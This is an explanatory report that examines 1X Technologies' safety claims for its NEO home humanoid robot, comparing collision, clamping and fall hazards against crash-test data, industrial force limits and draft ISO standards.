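# 1X Technologies' safety claims for its NEO home robot

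## NEO and what 1X says makes it safe

NEO is a walking humanoid robot for private homes, built by 1X Technologies. It is 5 ft 6 in (1.68 m) tall, weighs 66 lb (30 kg) and wears a knitted suit over a padded body. 1X opened pre-orders on 28 October 2025. NEO costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent, and Merritt (2026) reports that renters must commit to six months. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the company's launch statement, lists jobs that include folding laundry, tidying rooms, fetching things and opening the door to guests. If NEO cannot do a chore alone, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely. The statement promised first deliveries in 2026 and called NEO the safest humanoid on earth.

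1X began as Halodi Robotics in Moss, Norway. Bernt Børnich and three others founded it in May 2014, according to Segal's *1X*, a company profile published by the investment-research firm Contrary Research. Børnich is still chief executive. In March 2023 the company took its present name and raised $23.5 million in a round led by the OpenAI Startup Fund. Its first robot was EVE, a humanoid on wheels, which Halodi unveiled in 2017 and later offered to warehouses, hospitals and security firms. The American security company ADT agreed in March 2022 to take 140. With NEO Beta, an August 2024 prototype of EVE's successor that has legs instead of wheels, 1X turned to the home market alone, as Oitzman (2025) reported in *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder*.

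### The low-energy argument

Børnich's 2022 explanation of EVE's safety, given three years before NEO went on sale, is the fullest account of why such a robot should be safe. In *Engineering a ‘Soft Collision’ Between Humans and Humanoid Robots*, an interview on the blog of the engineering-software company Ansys, he started with factory robots, which move fast, almost stop to pick something up, then move fast again. He said they have to slow down because a moving arm has so much energy that if it touches anything, either that thing or the robot breaks. A factory can manage the danger with a controlled space and trained staff, which a home doesn't have.

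People manage without any of this because, according to Børnich, their movements have so little energy that the impacts don't matter. He said an office worker walking down a hallway isn't afraid of bumping into a colleague: "It might be awkward, but it's not dangerous." He even described picking up his coffee cup as a collision. He argued that a robot that moved the same way could bump into people without hurting them. EVE could still exert a lot of force while moving with minimal energy, he said, because "those two things aren't necessarily related".

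The physics is right as far as it goes. A moving body's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, however hard it pushes. Someone leaning on a stuck door pushes hard but has almost no kinetic energy. NEO's listed figures also support the hallway comparison. A 30 kg robot walking at 1.4 m/s has about 29 joules of kinetic energy, against 69 for a 70 kg adult at the same pace. But while NEO's weight is fixed, its software controls its speed from moment to moment, and 1X lists much higher top speeds. At its top running speed of 6.2 m/s, the robot has about 577 joules. At its top speed of 8 m/s, a hand has 64 times the energy it has at 1 m/s.

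The comparison to bumping into a colleague in the hallway also relies on a favorable case, because both people are adults who can see each other coming and put a hand out. Even a bump from someone walking normally can injure a toddler or an 85-year-old with brittle bones.

The design seems to have been justified at first by cost, control and dexterity rather than safety. Those were the reasons Børnich and his co-founder Phuong Nguyen gave when they explained EVE in Robohub's *Designing our home service robot from the ground up* (2016), which did not discuss injury to people. Ordinary robots, they wrote, use fast motors with heavy gearing. A gear ratio of 100 to 1 multiplies the motor's inertia by 10,000 at the joint, so the arm barely responds when something pushes on it. They wanted a backdrivable arm, one that gives way when pushed, because they could then control the contact forces and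 use the whole arm as a force sensor. Their arm weighed 3 kg, could hold 10 kg and moved at the touch of a finger. By 2019, Nash was introducing the motors to podcast listeners as a safety feature in *Halodi Robotics’ EVEr3* (2019). This history does not weaken the safety argument, since a joint that gives way can serve several purposes. It may explain why 1X gives far more detail about how the robot works than about what happens to a person it hits.

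Børnich has repeated the idea in other interviews. In *Tendons, Not Gears*, an undated video, he told Frick that humans are "inherently super low energy". He also made the stronger claim that safe interaction is a hardware problem, not an AI problem, and said this was why the company started with the motors. In Bridges' *1X at 10*, an anniversary interview, he again spoke of a "low energy hardware system". Other people's retellings are less precise. A podcast summary from NVIDIA says the tendon mechanism achieves low energy consumption, but a robot can use little electricity and still hit hard. Humanoid.guide's *Why NEO Represents More Than Just a Helping Hand*, an account of a TED demonstration, says other robots are dangerous because they are rigid and high-powered. The point about rigidity is fair, but power is a poor way to distinguish NEO from other robots because 1X also promotes its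 own motors as powerful.

Dar Sleeper, who leads product and design at 1X, changes the argument more. In a 2026 interview with Koetsier, in *Neo humanoid robot*, he repeated that NEO's moving limbs have much less energy and called competitors' robots "really risky" around people because they weigh 150 to 200 pounds or more and have stiff gears. In *When Will Robots Live With Us?*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Modern CTO, he said that a bump from NEO would not be "catastrophic", which is a weaker claim than saying it would be harmless. He also added a defence missing from Børnich's 2022 account, that NEO is so light and its joints give way so easily that somebody half his size could overpower it, for instance by kicking its knees. In the same conversation, he said NEO is at least as strong as any other robot. Being able to overpower NEO might help an alert adult who is already standing, but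 it would not protect a child who puts a hand in the wrong place.

### The published claims

In June 2026, 1X's product page, *NEO*, contained a mixture of safety claims, some in advertising copy under the words "Soft and Safe" and others in a table of specifications further down.

| Claim | Kind | What 1X leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of 66 lb (30 kg) | Measurement | Whether customers' robots will weigh the same |
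| HIC below 250 | Measurement or calculation | What hit the head, and how fast |
| "Low inertia" tendon drives | Design feature | The inertia |
| 95% backdrivability | Number without a definition | 95% of what |
| Body of deformable 3D-lattice polymer | Design feature | How thick and how stiff it is, and where |
| Covered joints, no pinch points | Design feature | Whether gaps between limbs and fingers count |
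| "Gentle", "safe movements" | Description | Everything |

NEO's weight is easy to check, though the stated figure has changed. 1X was aiming for 25 kg in August 2024, according to *1X unveils NEO Beta as it prepares to deploy humanoids into home* (Oitzman, 2024). The launch statement gave 66 lb (30 kg), as did Cool Hunting's *1X’s Dar Sleeper Wants the Future to Feel Familiar* (August 2026). Sleeper told the Modern CTO audience that the customers' version would weigh almost 60 lb (27 kg). NEO is light for a humanoid at any of these weights. Oitzman put Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 at 57 kg and Figure 02 at 70 kg, although the Unitree G1, at 35 kg, is not much heavier than NEO.

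The HIC figure looks most like a test result. HIC, the Head Injury Criterion, is a crash-test score for how hard and how long a blow accelerates the head, so it can't be interpreted without a description of the blow. 1X does not state which part of NEO struck the head, at what speed, whether the head was free to move, or whether the score came from a physical test or a simulation. The same table lists a hand speed of 8 m/s, but it is unclear whether the score applies at that speed.

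NEO's lattice padding and tendon drives, in which motors pull on synthetic cords with little gearing, are real design features, and there is good reason to want both. But their presence doesn't show how safe the robot is. 1X also describes NEO as having "low inertia" without giving a figure for the inertia.

1X covers NEO's joints from outside access and concludes that the surface is "entirely pinch proof", but the claim is narrower than it sounds. The covers should keep a finger out of the mechanism, but they may not keep it out of the crook of a bending elbow. The claim also cannot extend to the hands, which are designed to pinch. *NEO’s Hands* (2026), a 1X engineering article from July, lists "precision pinch under load" among their abilities.

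"Gentle" is closer to a design brief than a specification. Sleeper told Cool Hunting that Børnich kept bringing up Baymax, the inflatable caregiver in the film *Big Hero 6*, and the comfort it gave to a child. That is a sensible goal for a designer, but nobody can test it. The July article has better evidence in its slow-motion film of the robot's fingers yielding to a slap, a hammer and a closing drawer. The film shows that the hand gives way to a blow from outside, but not how hard it can squeeze someone's fingers.

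### Low energy and limited force

Børnich was right that force and energy are different. The distinction helps his case, but it also means that low energy doesn't prevent a robot from exerting a strong force. A hand that closes slowly on a child's wrist has almost no kinetic energy, but it can keep pressing for as long as the motors pull. The harm depends on how hard it presses and for how long.

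Researchers who assess robot arms treat impact and clamping as separate dangers. In *Investigation of Safety in Human-Robot-Interaction*, Lens and von Stryk (2012) estimated the worst-case forces of both for BioRob, a lightweight, tendon-driven arm. They also warned that springy joints can store energy and become a hazard. That warning may matter less for NEO, since Sleeper told Koetsier that its tendon system makes springs at the joints unnecessary.

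The relevant figure for clamping is the maximum force that NEO will apply to a person. 1X appears never to have published this limit for the whole robot. The launch statement, the product page and the February 2026 version of the order page do not give one. The July 2026 article on the hands gives force figures, but only to show what the hands can do. A fingertip can flex with up to 45 newtons of force, about the weight of 4.6 kg. The wrist can produce 17.75 newton-metres of torque, or nearly 180 newtons of force 10 cm from the joint.

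The advertised lifting figures allow a rough estimate of the force the rest of the body can exert. Holding up the listed arm payload of 18 lb takes about 80 newtons. Lifting 154 lb takes about 685 newtons, though 1X does not explain what posture NEO uses or how it divides the load between its limbs. A buyer can infer that NEO can push at least this hard in some positions, but not the maximum force it could exert on someone caught between its arm and a kitchen counter.

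1X may well cap these forces in software. The company says every joint of the hand is force-controlled and can measure how hard something pushes on it, so a cap should be possible. It would be useful, but it would protect people differently from a soft body.

### When the software gets it wrong

Engineers distinguish intrinsic safety, which comes from the body itself and holds even when the software makes a mistake, from functional safety, which depends on sensors and controllers detecting a danger and responding reliably. Suppose NEO is pouring tea from a kettle, one of the tasks 1X lists for the new hands, and a four-year-old runs round the corner into its arm. The arm is light, the padding compresses and the joints give way, which helps the child even if the cameras never detected them. This is what Børnich means by a hardware problem.

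Hot water from a kettle can scald a child whether the robot holding it is soft or steel, and an arm that gives way when the child runs into it may tip the kettle. To prevent a scald, NEO has to detect the child in time, stop pouring, and hold the kettle level or move it out of reach. It has to do this every time, even in bad light and with a chair in the way. This is functional safety, and padding cannot replace it. Børnich's claim that safety is not an AI problem can therefore be true only of some injuries.

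Four kinds of harm need separate treatment. The low-energy argument addresses only collision, in which a moving part of NEO strikes someone. The claims about NEO's weight, drives, padding and HIC score, which make up most of the published claims, also concern collision. For clamping, in which NEO traps and presses a part of someone's body, 1X offers covered joints and, in principle, backdrivability, but gives no force limit.

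Børnich could largely leave aside the danger of falling in 2022, because EVE had wheels. NEO has legs and needs continuous powered control to stay upright. If it falls onto someone, gravity supplies the energy, however gently the motors move. Its low weight helps, and its padding may too, but 1X's specifications include no figure for a fall.

The remaining kind of harm comes from what NEO carries or does. Examples include the kettle, a knife left within a child's reach, and a pan left on a lit stove. NEO can cause such injuries without touching anyone. The safety block of the specification table has entries for the body, the joints, the HIC score, the drives and waterproofing, but none for this kind of harm.

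## How the design softens a collision, and where it stops helping

When a robot's arm hits someone, the force depends on the motor, the arm and its covering. NEO differs from a factory robot in all three.

### From the motor to the joint

A spinning motor resists sudden changes of speed, and gears magnify that resistance. If the motor turns N times for every turn of the joint, anything that pushes on the joint has to overcome the rotor's own inertia multiplied by N squared:

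$$I_{reflected} = N^2 \times I_{rotor}$$

A rotor's reflected inertia at the joint grows with the square of the gear ratio, N, because the rotor has to speed up N times as much as the joint and the gears then multiply its resistance by N. In July 2026, 1X gave ratios of roughly 5:1 to 15:1 for NEO's hands and described 100:1 and 200:1 as common in the field. With identical rotors, a 10:1 drive has a hundredth of the reflected inertia of a 100:1 drive.

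The real gain is smaller, because gears also multiply torque. A motor at 10:1 needs ten times the torque of a motor at 100:1 to lift the same cup. Making the motor ten times as long is one way to get that torque, but it also gives the rotor ten times the inertia. Reflected inertia then falls to a tenth instead of a hundredth, which is still well worth having. Better motors help, and the company's founders claimed on Robohub in 2016 that theirs had almost four times the torque-to-weight ratio of any other motor on sale. 1X also puts the hand's motors in the forearm, which keeps the fingers light but adds weight further up the arm.

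1X appears not to have published gear ratios for NEO's arms or legs. The closest figures come from a company essay quoted in Robots Around the House's *Neo’s unique gearless design*, a forum post from before NEO went on sale. According to the essay, 80:1 gearing can make a humanoid's leg move as though it had a 24 kg weight on the foot, and 1X's system cuts this to 0.5 kg. With the same rotor, this 48-fold reduction would require a ratio of about 12:1, which is in line with the hands. A heavier rotor would require an even lower ratio. But the essay describes an earlier design, and it covers legs rather than arms, which are more likely to hit someone.

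### From the limb to the skin

Someone struck by NEO's hand feels only part of the robot's 30 kg, because the wrist, elbow and shoulder bend and the rest of the body lags behind. This part, called the effective mass, changes with the pose and is larger in a straight-armed jab than in a sideways swing.

1X gives no effective mass for NEO. If it is 1 kg at the hand, then at the listed top hand speed of 8.0 m/s the hand has 32 joules of kinetic energy, as much as a 1 kg bag of sugar dropped from over 3 metres. At 1 m/s it has half a joule, as much as the same bag dropped from 5 cm.

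Padding lowers the peak force by making the contact last longer. If that 1 kg hand hits something immovable at 8 m/s, the average force is 1,600 newtons if it stops in 5 milliseconds and 400 newtons if it stops in 20. Padding also spreads the force over more skin. But stopping from 8 m/s in 20 milliseconds at a constant rate takes 8 cm. NEO's fingers are not that thick, although they can provide some of the distance by folding back.

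It is less clear how much the tendon drive helps at the moment of a hard blow. The best evidence comes from German Aerospace Center crash tests reported in *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009). In a car-testing laboratory, the researchers drove a 14 kg robot arm with an effective mass of about 4 kg into a crash-test dummy at up to 2 m/s. At 2 m/s the blow to the head lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds and was nearly over before the torque at the joint began to rise. Soft covering did help, but making the joint softer in simulation didn't change the head-injury score. Detecting the collision instantly and reacting within a millisecond made no difference either, because the motors could not remove the energy fast enough.

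For a hard knock on the head, NEO's light limbs and padding probably matter more than how easily its joints give. The drive may still matter for two reasons. The German arm's slightly flexible joints already kept the motor's inertia from adding to the blow, but in a stiff, heavily geared robot that inertia would count, and low gearing would reduce it. Padding may also prolong the contact, giving the joint time to move. The researchers expected softer joints to help in collisions with softer parts of the body, such as an upper arm, for the same reason.

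### What an HIC below 250 means

1X lists a Head Injury Criterion below 250. The formula is:

$$HIC = \max_{t_1,t_2}\left\{(t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2}a\,dt\right]^{2.5}\right\}$$

Here a is the head's acceleration in g and t is time in seconds. The calculation uses the stretch of the blow that gives the highest score, with its length usually limited to 15 or 36 milliseconds. A steady 57 g for 10 milliseconds gives a score of about 250. Because of the power of 2.5, doubling the acceleration multiplies the score by nearly six.

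The American crash standard FMVSS 208 uses the 15-millisecond version. It allows 700 for an adult dummy, 570 for a three-year-old and 390 for a one-year-old, so 250 is below all three limits. But these limits are for surviving a car crash, and a family would expect a home robot to be much safer than that.

A robot can also score below 250, the figure 1X publishes for NEO, without being safe. Haddadin and colleagues then tested three industrial robots against a simplified dummy head. The largest, which weighed 2,350 kg and had an effective mass of 1,870 kg, scored 246 at 3.7 m/s.

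This happens because the score levels off as the robot gets heavier. Once the robot is much heavier than the head, being hit by it at 2 m/s is like running into a wall at 2 m/s. Haddadin and colleagues concluded that HIC was the wrong measure for robots working with people. Park, Haddadin and Albu-Schäffer (2011) repeated the point, noting that no service robot of the time was fast enough to reach dangerous scores.

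NEO's hands may be fast enough for HIC to be of some use, since car crash tests start at around 10 m/s. The score would still depend heavily on the robot's pose. Suppose the 1 kg hand hits a 4.5 kg head at 8 m/s, and the two are moving together after 5 milliseconds. The head accelerates at about 30 g, and the HIC is about 24. If the effective mass were 4 kg, as in the German arm, the HIC would be about 260. 1X's figure is therefore believable even at top speed, at least for a loose swing of the arm, though the company has not described the blow that produced it.

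### Injuries that HIC does not measure

A knuckle can break a cheekbone without moving the head much. Haddadin and colleagues recorded contact forces in the kilonewton range, enough to break some facial bones, even though the HIC scores were low. They took 660 newtons as the force that breaks the upper jaw.

In their simplest model, peak force rises in proportion to speed but only with the square root of the combined effective mass of hand and head. With their figure for jaw stiffness, an unpadded 1 kg hand at 8 m/s would produce about 2,300 newtons. A perfect pad, pushing back with a constant 660 newtons, would need to be about 4 cm deep to absorb the blow. At 2 m/s, it would need to be only 2.5 mm deep. NEO's padding could thus be very good at everyday speeds and inadequate at the top speed on the specification sheet. How fast 1X lets the hands move near people is therefore one of the most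 important facts about NEO's safety, and the specifications do not include it.

The forehead is tougher. In the cadaver experiments that Haddadin and colleagues cite, skulls usually survived impacts below 50 joules, though another study found fractures at 37 joules. The imagined hand's 32 joules is only 5 joules below that lower figure.

These are cautious estimates, and the tests on a living person are more encouraging. The researchers had the 14 kg arm hit a volunteer's chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 m/s and his head at up to 1.5 m/s. The robot was programmed to keep moving despite the collision, and he was not injured. This is good evidence for 1X's general idea that a light arm at moderate speed does little harm to a healthy adult, as long as the contact is blunt and the person is free to move away.

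It is weaker evidence for anyone else. Haddadin and colleagues warned that the fracture data cannot be applied to children or elderly people. HIC also leaves out the neck and the eyes. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, tells factories in its guidance that a robot must never touch sensitive areas such as the eyes or larynx. That is hard to guarantee in a home. NEO's fingers are about the size of a person's, and its hands are roughly level with a toddler's face when its arms hang down.

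A lawsuit about a different humanoid also concerns impact force. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He alleges that Figure dismissed him for raising safety concerns. *'Skull-Cracking Force'* (Kalil, 2025) reports that Gruendel alleges in the complaint that the Figure 02 robot struck with more than 20 times the force that causes pain. Robotics & Automation News (2025) adds the allegation that this was over twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. Gruendel also says a malfunctioning robot gashed a steel refrigerator door, though the two reports disagree about how deeply. Figure says it fired him for poor performance and calls his claims false.

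None of this is evidence about NEO, which weighs less than half as much as the Figure robot and has a different kind of drive. But the alleged tests compared the force of a blow with the thresholds for pain and fracture, and the same comparison for NEO would be more informative than an HIC score.

### How hard NEO can press

NEO's low weight is a real advantage if the robot clamps someone's head against a wall. A head that is free to move gets pushed away, so beyond a certain point a heavier robot does little extra harm, but a clamped head has to stop the robot. Haddadin and colleagues simulated clamped impacts to the upper jaw at 2 m/s. The 14 kg arm produced 1,200 newtons and the 2,350 kg robot produced 23,600. Both would break the bone, but the light arm was safe at 1 m/s.

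For slow, sustained pressing, the usual reference is ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that share space with workers. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) prints the limits that the specification adopted:

| Part of the body | Sustained force (N) | Peak pressure (N/cm²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face | 65 | 110 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110–130 |
| Neck | 150 | 140–210 |
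| Chest | 140 | 120–170 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190–300 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 180–190 |

A robot has to stay within both the pressure and the force limits. The pressure limits mark the onset of pain in tests on 100 people, and the force limits come from a review of 180 publications. Both double for a brief bump, except on the face and skull. The limits are cautious but provisional. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, a later study with volunteers, found the existing data too thin to replace them. DGUV states that its guidance does not cover household robots, so NEO can exceed these limits without breaking a rule, but they are still the best available measure of what counts as "gentle".

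One NEO fingertip can press with up to 45 newtons, which is within every force limit in the table. Spread over a square centimetre of soft fingertip, that force is also harmless by these standards. But NEO can hold a screwdriver, and the same force through a tip of a tenth of a square centimetre gives 450 N/cm², well over every pressure limit. If four fingers closed on a child's hand at full force, the total would be 180 newtons, above the limit of 140, which was meant for adults at work.

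Holding up NEO's arm payload takes 80 newtons, which is over the limit for the face but under the other limits. Its heaviest lift takes about 685 newtons, nearly five times the limit for the chest. But NEO cannot apply that much force wherever it touches someone, because a lift can use both arms and the legs with the load close to the body, while a hand at the end of an outstretched arm has much less leverage. Friction with the floor also limits how hard NEO can push sideways. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, a 30 kg robot will slip at about 180 newtons. That limit does not apply if NEO has its back against a wall or traps someone between its arm and body.

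A nearly straight arm is the worst case. As an elbow straightens, a small torque at the joint produces a very large force along the arm, which is why people brace their legs almost straight to shift a heavy wardrobe. Haddadin and colleagues calculated that their light arm, moving slowly, could break a trapped person's jaw if contact began within roughly the last 27 cm before full stretch. The head would hardly accelerate, so HIC would not reflect the injury. A collision detector that reacted at 10% of the maximum torque shrank the dangerous zone to about 2 cm, so even the light arm depended on software monitoring its joints for its safety.

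To address the risk of clamping, 1X says the hand's force-controlled joints yield when someone pushes on them. This is partly mechanical, because a joint with little friction and low reflected inertia moves easily when its motor is slack. But when the motor is pulling, the joint yields only to a push stronger than that pull, which software controls. If the software mistakes a person's wrist for a door handle and commands a full-strength grip, the hand will grip at full strength even though it is backdrivable.

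The drive does make it easier to write software that limits contact force. At high gear ratios, friction makes that force hard to estimate from the motor current. At low ratios the current is a fair guide, and 1X lists a torque accuracy of 2%. A force cap on NEO could therefore be precise, but it would also have to be dependable. Under DGUV's guidance, anyone measuring a factory robot's contact forces must ignore every limit on force or speed that is not a designated safety function, and assume the worst case instead. Those safety functions need a control system that keeps working after a single fault. 1X does not appear to have said whether any limit on NEO's strength is built to that standard.

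If NEO has no brakes that hold its joints in place, cutting the power should also release a trapped hand more easily than with a heavily geared robot, whose joints can stay locked. But a legged robot will fall if all its joints go slack.

### Worn and broken tendons

Tendons wear out, and 1X lists their life as 2,000,000 cycles at nominal load and 100,000 at peak load, which is three times nominal. Tripling the load cuts the life by a factor of 20. Both figures have the note "1 day service replacement", which presumably means that a technician can fit a new tendon within a day. The page doesn't define a cycle. A leg tendon would last about 18 months at nominal load if each stride counts as one cycle and NEO takes one stride per second for an hour a day. Heavy lifting would shorten that. The July article reports that wrist joints lasted well beyond 2 million cycles under high loads, but it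 doesn't state how many joints were tested or how they eventually failed.

A tendon can only pull, so a joint that loses one goes weak in at least one direction. In a clamping accident, this is a better failure than a jammed gearbox because the grip loosens. It is more dangerous when NEO is carrying something, since a snapped finger or elbow tendon could make it drop a pan of hot oil. If a second tendon pulls the joint the other way, the limb could also jerk in that direction until the controller reacts. The padding and suit should contain the loose end of the cord. 1X has not explained whether NEO can detect a fraying tendon before it breaks, or whether any joint has a spare. This matters most for the legs, where losing a single tendon mid-stride could make the robot fall.

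## Falls and the unfinished safety standards

NEO could fall for reasons other than a snapped tendon. It stays upright through active balance, in which sensors measure how far it is tipping and motors shift its weight or move a foot before the tilt gets too large. This requires power and working software whenever NEO is standing. Even with both, it can trip on a toy or slip on a wet floor. Fortune (2025) reported two days after pre-orders opened that NEO sometimes falls over.

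### Why an emergency stop can topple a robot

On a typical factory robot, the emergency stop cuts the power and brakes lock the joints. The arm stays in place because its base is bolted down. A walking robot, by contrast, collapses if its joints go slack and may still tip over if they lock. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by a study group of the engineers' association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) warn that designers must assume a locked pose is unstable.

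Agility Robotics, an Oregon company whose humanoid Digit works in warehouses and factories, found that a safety device can create a new danger. *Built for the Real World*, an undated company article from before September 2026, describes how Digit's safety system changed. The third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall if it lost communication with the controller. Next, the company put a dedicated safety computer inside Digit that could intervene when the main control system made an error. It also added a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before cutting its power, whereas a category 0 stop cuts the power at once. Agility still did not think this was enough to protect people, and it kept every Digit it deployed behind barriers.

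Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is the first model meant to work without them. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that it watches for people and responds by moving out of the way, stopping or sitting down. Sitting reduces how far it can fall. Even so, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) calls legged humanoids a bigger safety risk near people than similar wheeled machines.

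The safety block of 1X's specification table has no entry for how NEO stops. The right way to stop would depend on the accident. If NEO has trapped someone's hand, its arms should go slack at once, but its legs should keep working until it has sat down. The leg controls would then have to keep working despite whatever fault caused the stop. A home robot also can't sit down every time somebody comes near, because the interruptions would keep it from finishing chores such as washing the dishes.

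### The energy in a fall

The simplest model of a fall treats NEO as a uniform rod that starts upright and at rest, then pivots about its feet. Its centre of mass drops by half its height, L, which releases:

$$E = \frac{mgL}{2} = 30 \times 9.81 \times 0.84 \approx 250\ \text{J}$$

If all of this energy goes into the rotation, the top of the rod lands at:

$$v = \sqrt{3gL} \approx 7\ \text{m/s}$$

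If NEO toppled like a rod, the effective mass at its head would be a third of its total mass, or 10 kg. Being hit by its head at the end of the fall would be like being hit by a 10 kg weight dropped from 2.5 metres.

The speed of a fall does not depend on mass, so a 60 kg robot of NEO's height would land just as fast as NEO, but with twice the energy. A 70 kg adult of the same height would release about 580 joules if they fell stiffly, although people usually step or put out their hands.

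If NEO lost power, its knees and hips would probably buckle, because its joints move easily. It would release the same total energy by the time it lay flat, but in several smaller impacts, and its head would probably land more slowly. A heavily geared robot is more likely to stay stiff and topple in one piece, so backdrivable joints may be an advantage here. Walking at 1.4 m/s would add only about 29 joules to the fall, but running at the listed top speed would add 577, more than the fall itself releases.

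A controlled fall could greatly reduce the impact. If NEO squatted until its centre of mass was at half its normal height, the motors would absorb half the energy before it tipped. NEO would have to act quickly, since a rod that starts from rest at a 5-degree tilt hits the floor in about 1.2 seconds. It would also need working leg motors, which it might not have if a power failure caused the fall.

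Padding can't do much in the worst case, where NEO's head lands on someone lying on a hard floor. Even a perfect pad would have to be about 37 cm thick to absorb 250 joules without exceeding 660 newtons, the force that can break an upper jaw. Padding would help far more in a glancing blow, or if the person were free to move.

The danger to a small child depends largely on where the child is standing. Suppose NEO topples like a rod towards a toddler 85 cm tall. If the toddler is 1.45 metres from its feet, the robot's head strikes theirs at about 5 m/s. The impact carries roughly 120 joules, though a child who is knocked away would absorb only part of that. If the toddler is half a metre away, NEO's body hits them much more gently, at 1.5 m/s, but the robot may then push the child to the floor and land on top of them. NEO weighs 294 newtons, more than twice the 140 newtons of sustained force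 that the industrial guidance allows on an adult worker's chest, and a toddler couldn't push it off. Whether NEO would detect the child and roll away is a question of functional safety.

### Brooks's three-metre warning

The roboticist Rodney Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from any full-size walking robot. He has been building humanoids since 1992, though his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for some customers. He gave his reasons in September 2025, a month before NEO went on sale.

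In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks writes that people walk with springy legs that store energy in one step and reuse it in the next. Today's humanoids have stiff legs, and when they start to tip, powerful motors pump in a lot of energy to correct them. If the correction works, the legs push that energy out against the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds. If it fails, the metal legs swing through the air with that energy and hit anyone in the way.

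He argues that small humanoids give people false confidence. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass, so he reckons it needs eight times the energy.

Brooks's figure is too low for toppling. If one robot is twice as tall as another of the same shape and density, it has eight times the mass and its centre of mass is twice as high, so its fall releases sixteen times the energy. In general, the energy of a fall for such robots grows with the fourth power of height.

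But NEO weighs 30 kg, much less than this scaling predicts. Scaled up to NEO's height, the average humanoid in the IEEE group's survey (163 cm, 66 kg) would weigh about 72 kg, and so would the Unitree G1 (about 1.3 metres, 35 kg). In the rod model, the G1 releases about 230 joules in a fall, only slightly less than NEO's 250. NEO's toppling energy is close to that of the smaller robots that people already feel comfortable standing beside, though their comfort doesn't prove that those robots are safe.

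The concern about stiff, energetic legs also applies less to NEO. A flailing leg carries some of its energy in the spinning rotors of its motors, and low gearing reduces that energy. According to figures in 1X's essay on its earlier design, the rotors carry about 2 joules when the foot moves at 3 m/s, compared with 108 joules with conventional gears. The leg itself adds further energy in both cases. The IEEE group also lists 1X as one of only two makers in its survey whose robots are not covered in metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

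Falling remains a hazard. In a reply to a reader, Brooks recalled being far too close to a Digit when it fell a few years earlier. He considers wheeled robots inherently safer because a power failure alone can make a legged robot fall on someone. The same is true of NEO. Three metres is a cautious distance from a robot 1.68 metres tall, even if it stumbles before it lands, but people can't stay that far away while it hands them a cup.

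### The standard for homes and the standard for balance

ISO, the international standards body, has one safety standard for robots in homes and is writing another for robots that balance, but neither is intended for a home robot that balances.

The home standard is ISO 13482, published in 2014 for personal care robots. It covers "mobile servant robots", a category that seems to include NEO, and allows for contact with people. But according to its summary (ISO, 2014), the standard does not apply to robots travelling faster than 20 km/h, and NEO's listed top running speed is 6.2 m/s, or 22 km/h. 1X could solve this by limiting the speed of the robots it sells, and Mchunu (2026) notes in *1X NEO Review (2026)* that there is little independent evidence that NEO can sustain that speed.

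ISO 13482 requires designers to minimise instability caused by failures or foreseeable misuse, and refers them to wheelchair tests for ways to measure stability. Prather and Keller point out that such tests don't cover machines that balance themselves or move their own feet. 1X could therefore follow the standard and still have no agreed way to show that NEO is stable enough.

By June 2026 a second edition of the standard had reached the final draft stage, in which ISO's national members vote on the finished text. The new edition, retitled *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, widens the scope to service robots in general, including commercial ones, and adds material on functional safety.

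Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision leaves the hardest problem unsolved. In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships*, a May 2026 interview in IEEE Spectrum, he argued that a home robot's safety can't be measured from the machine alone, because the robot and the people around it change each other's behaviour. He said the standard recognises dangers such as unpredictable behaviour but sets no binding criteria or test methods for them and has no means of enforcement. He also asked whose way of walking should count as normal, given that older people, often the main intended users, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard.

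The complaint about enforcement is a little unfair, since ISO standards are voluntary and governments are responsible for enforcement. Lee's main point is easy to apply to NEO, though. An unsteady 80-year-old might grab the robot's arm for support. If NEO's weight acts 12 cm behind its toes, a steady pull of about 30 newtons at a height of 1.2 metres will tip it over unless it leans back or takes a step. A 60 kg robot with the same feet could resist twice as much. NEO's low weight makes its falls less harmful but also makes it easier to pull over, a danger that a test in an empty room would miss.

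The new standard, ISO 25785-1, does cover robots that actively balance and could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels. It was a newly approved project in September 2025, and by June 2026 ISO's experts were reviewing a committee draft. At least two more rounds of approval normally follow. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a German project page, lists a parallel European version that began in January 2026.

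But the draft applies only to industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict public access. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* excludes household robots and suggests ISO 13482 for their requirements. That leaves a maker of walking home robots with the wheelchair tests. 1X could still use methods from the industrial standard once it is finished, and a careful company probably would.

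### What a test would have to show

A rule for balance is hard to write because the usual measure of reliability doesn't suit it. Engineers must show that a typical high-risk safety function on an industrial robot fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. If 10,000 NEOs each walked for two hours a day, they would walk 7.3 million hours a year, so a system that only just met this target could fail dangerously about seven times a year across the fleet.

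Operating experience alone can't yet confirm that any humanoid has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Confirming that with 95% confidence would take about 3 million hours without such a failure. Agility's robots, which have worked for paying customers for years, had logged about 65,000 hours by September 2026.

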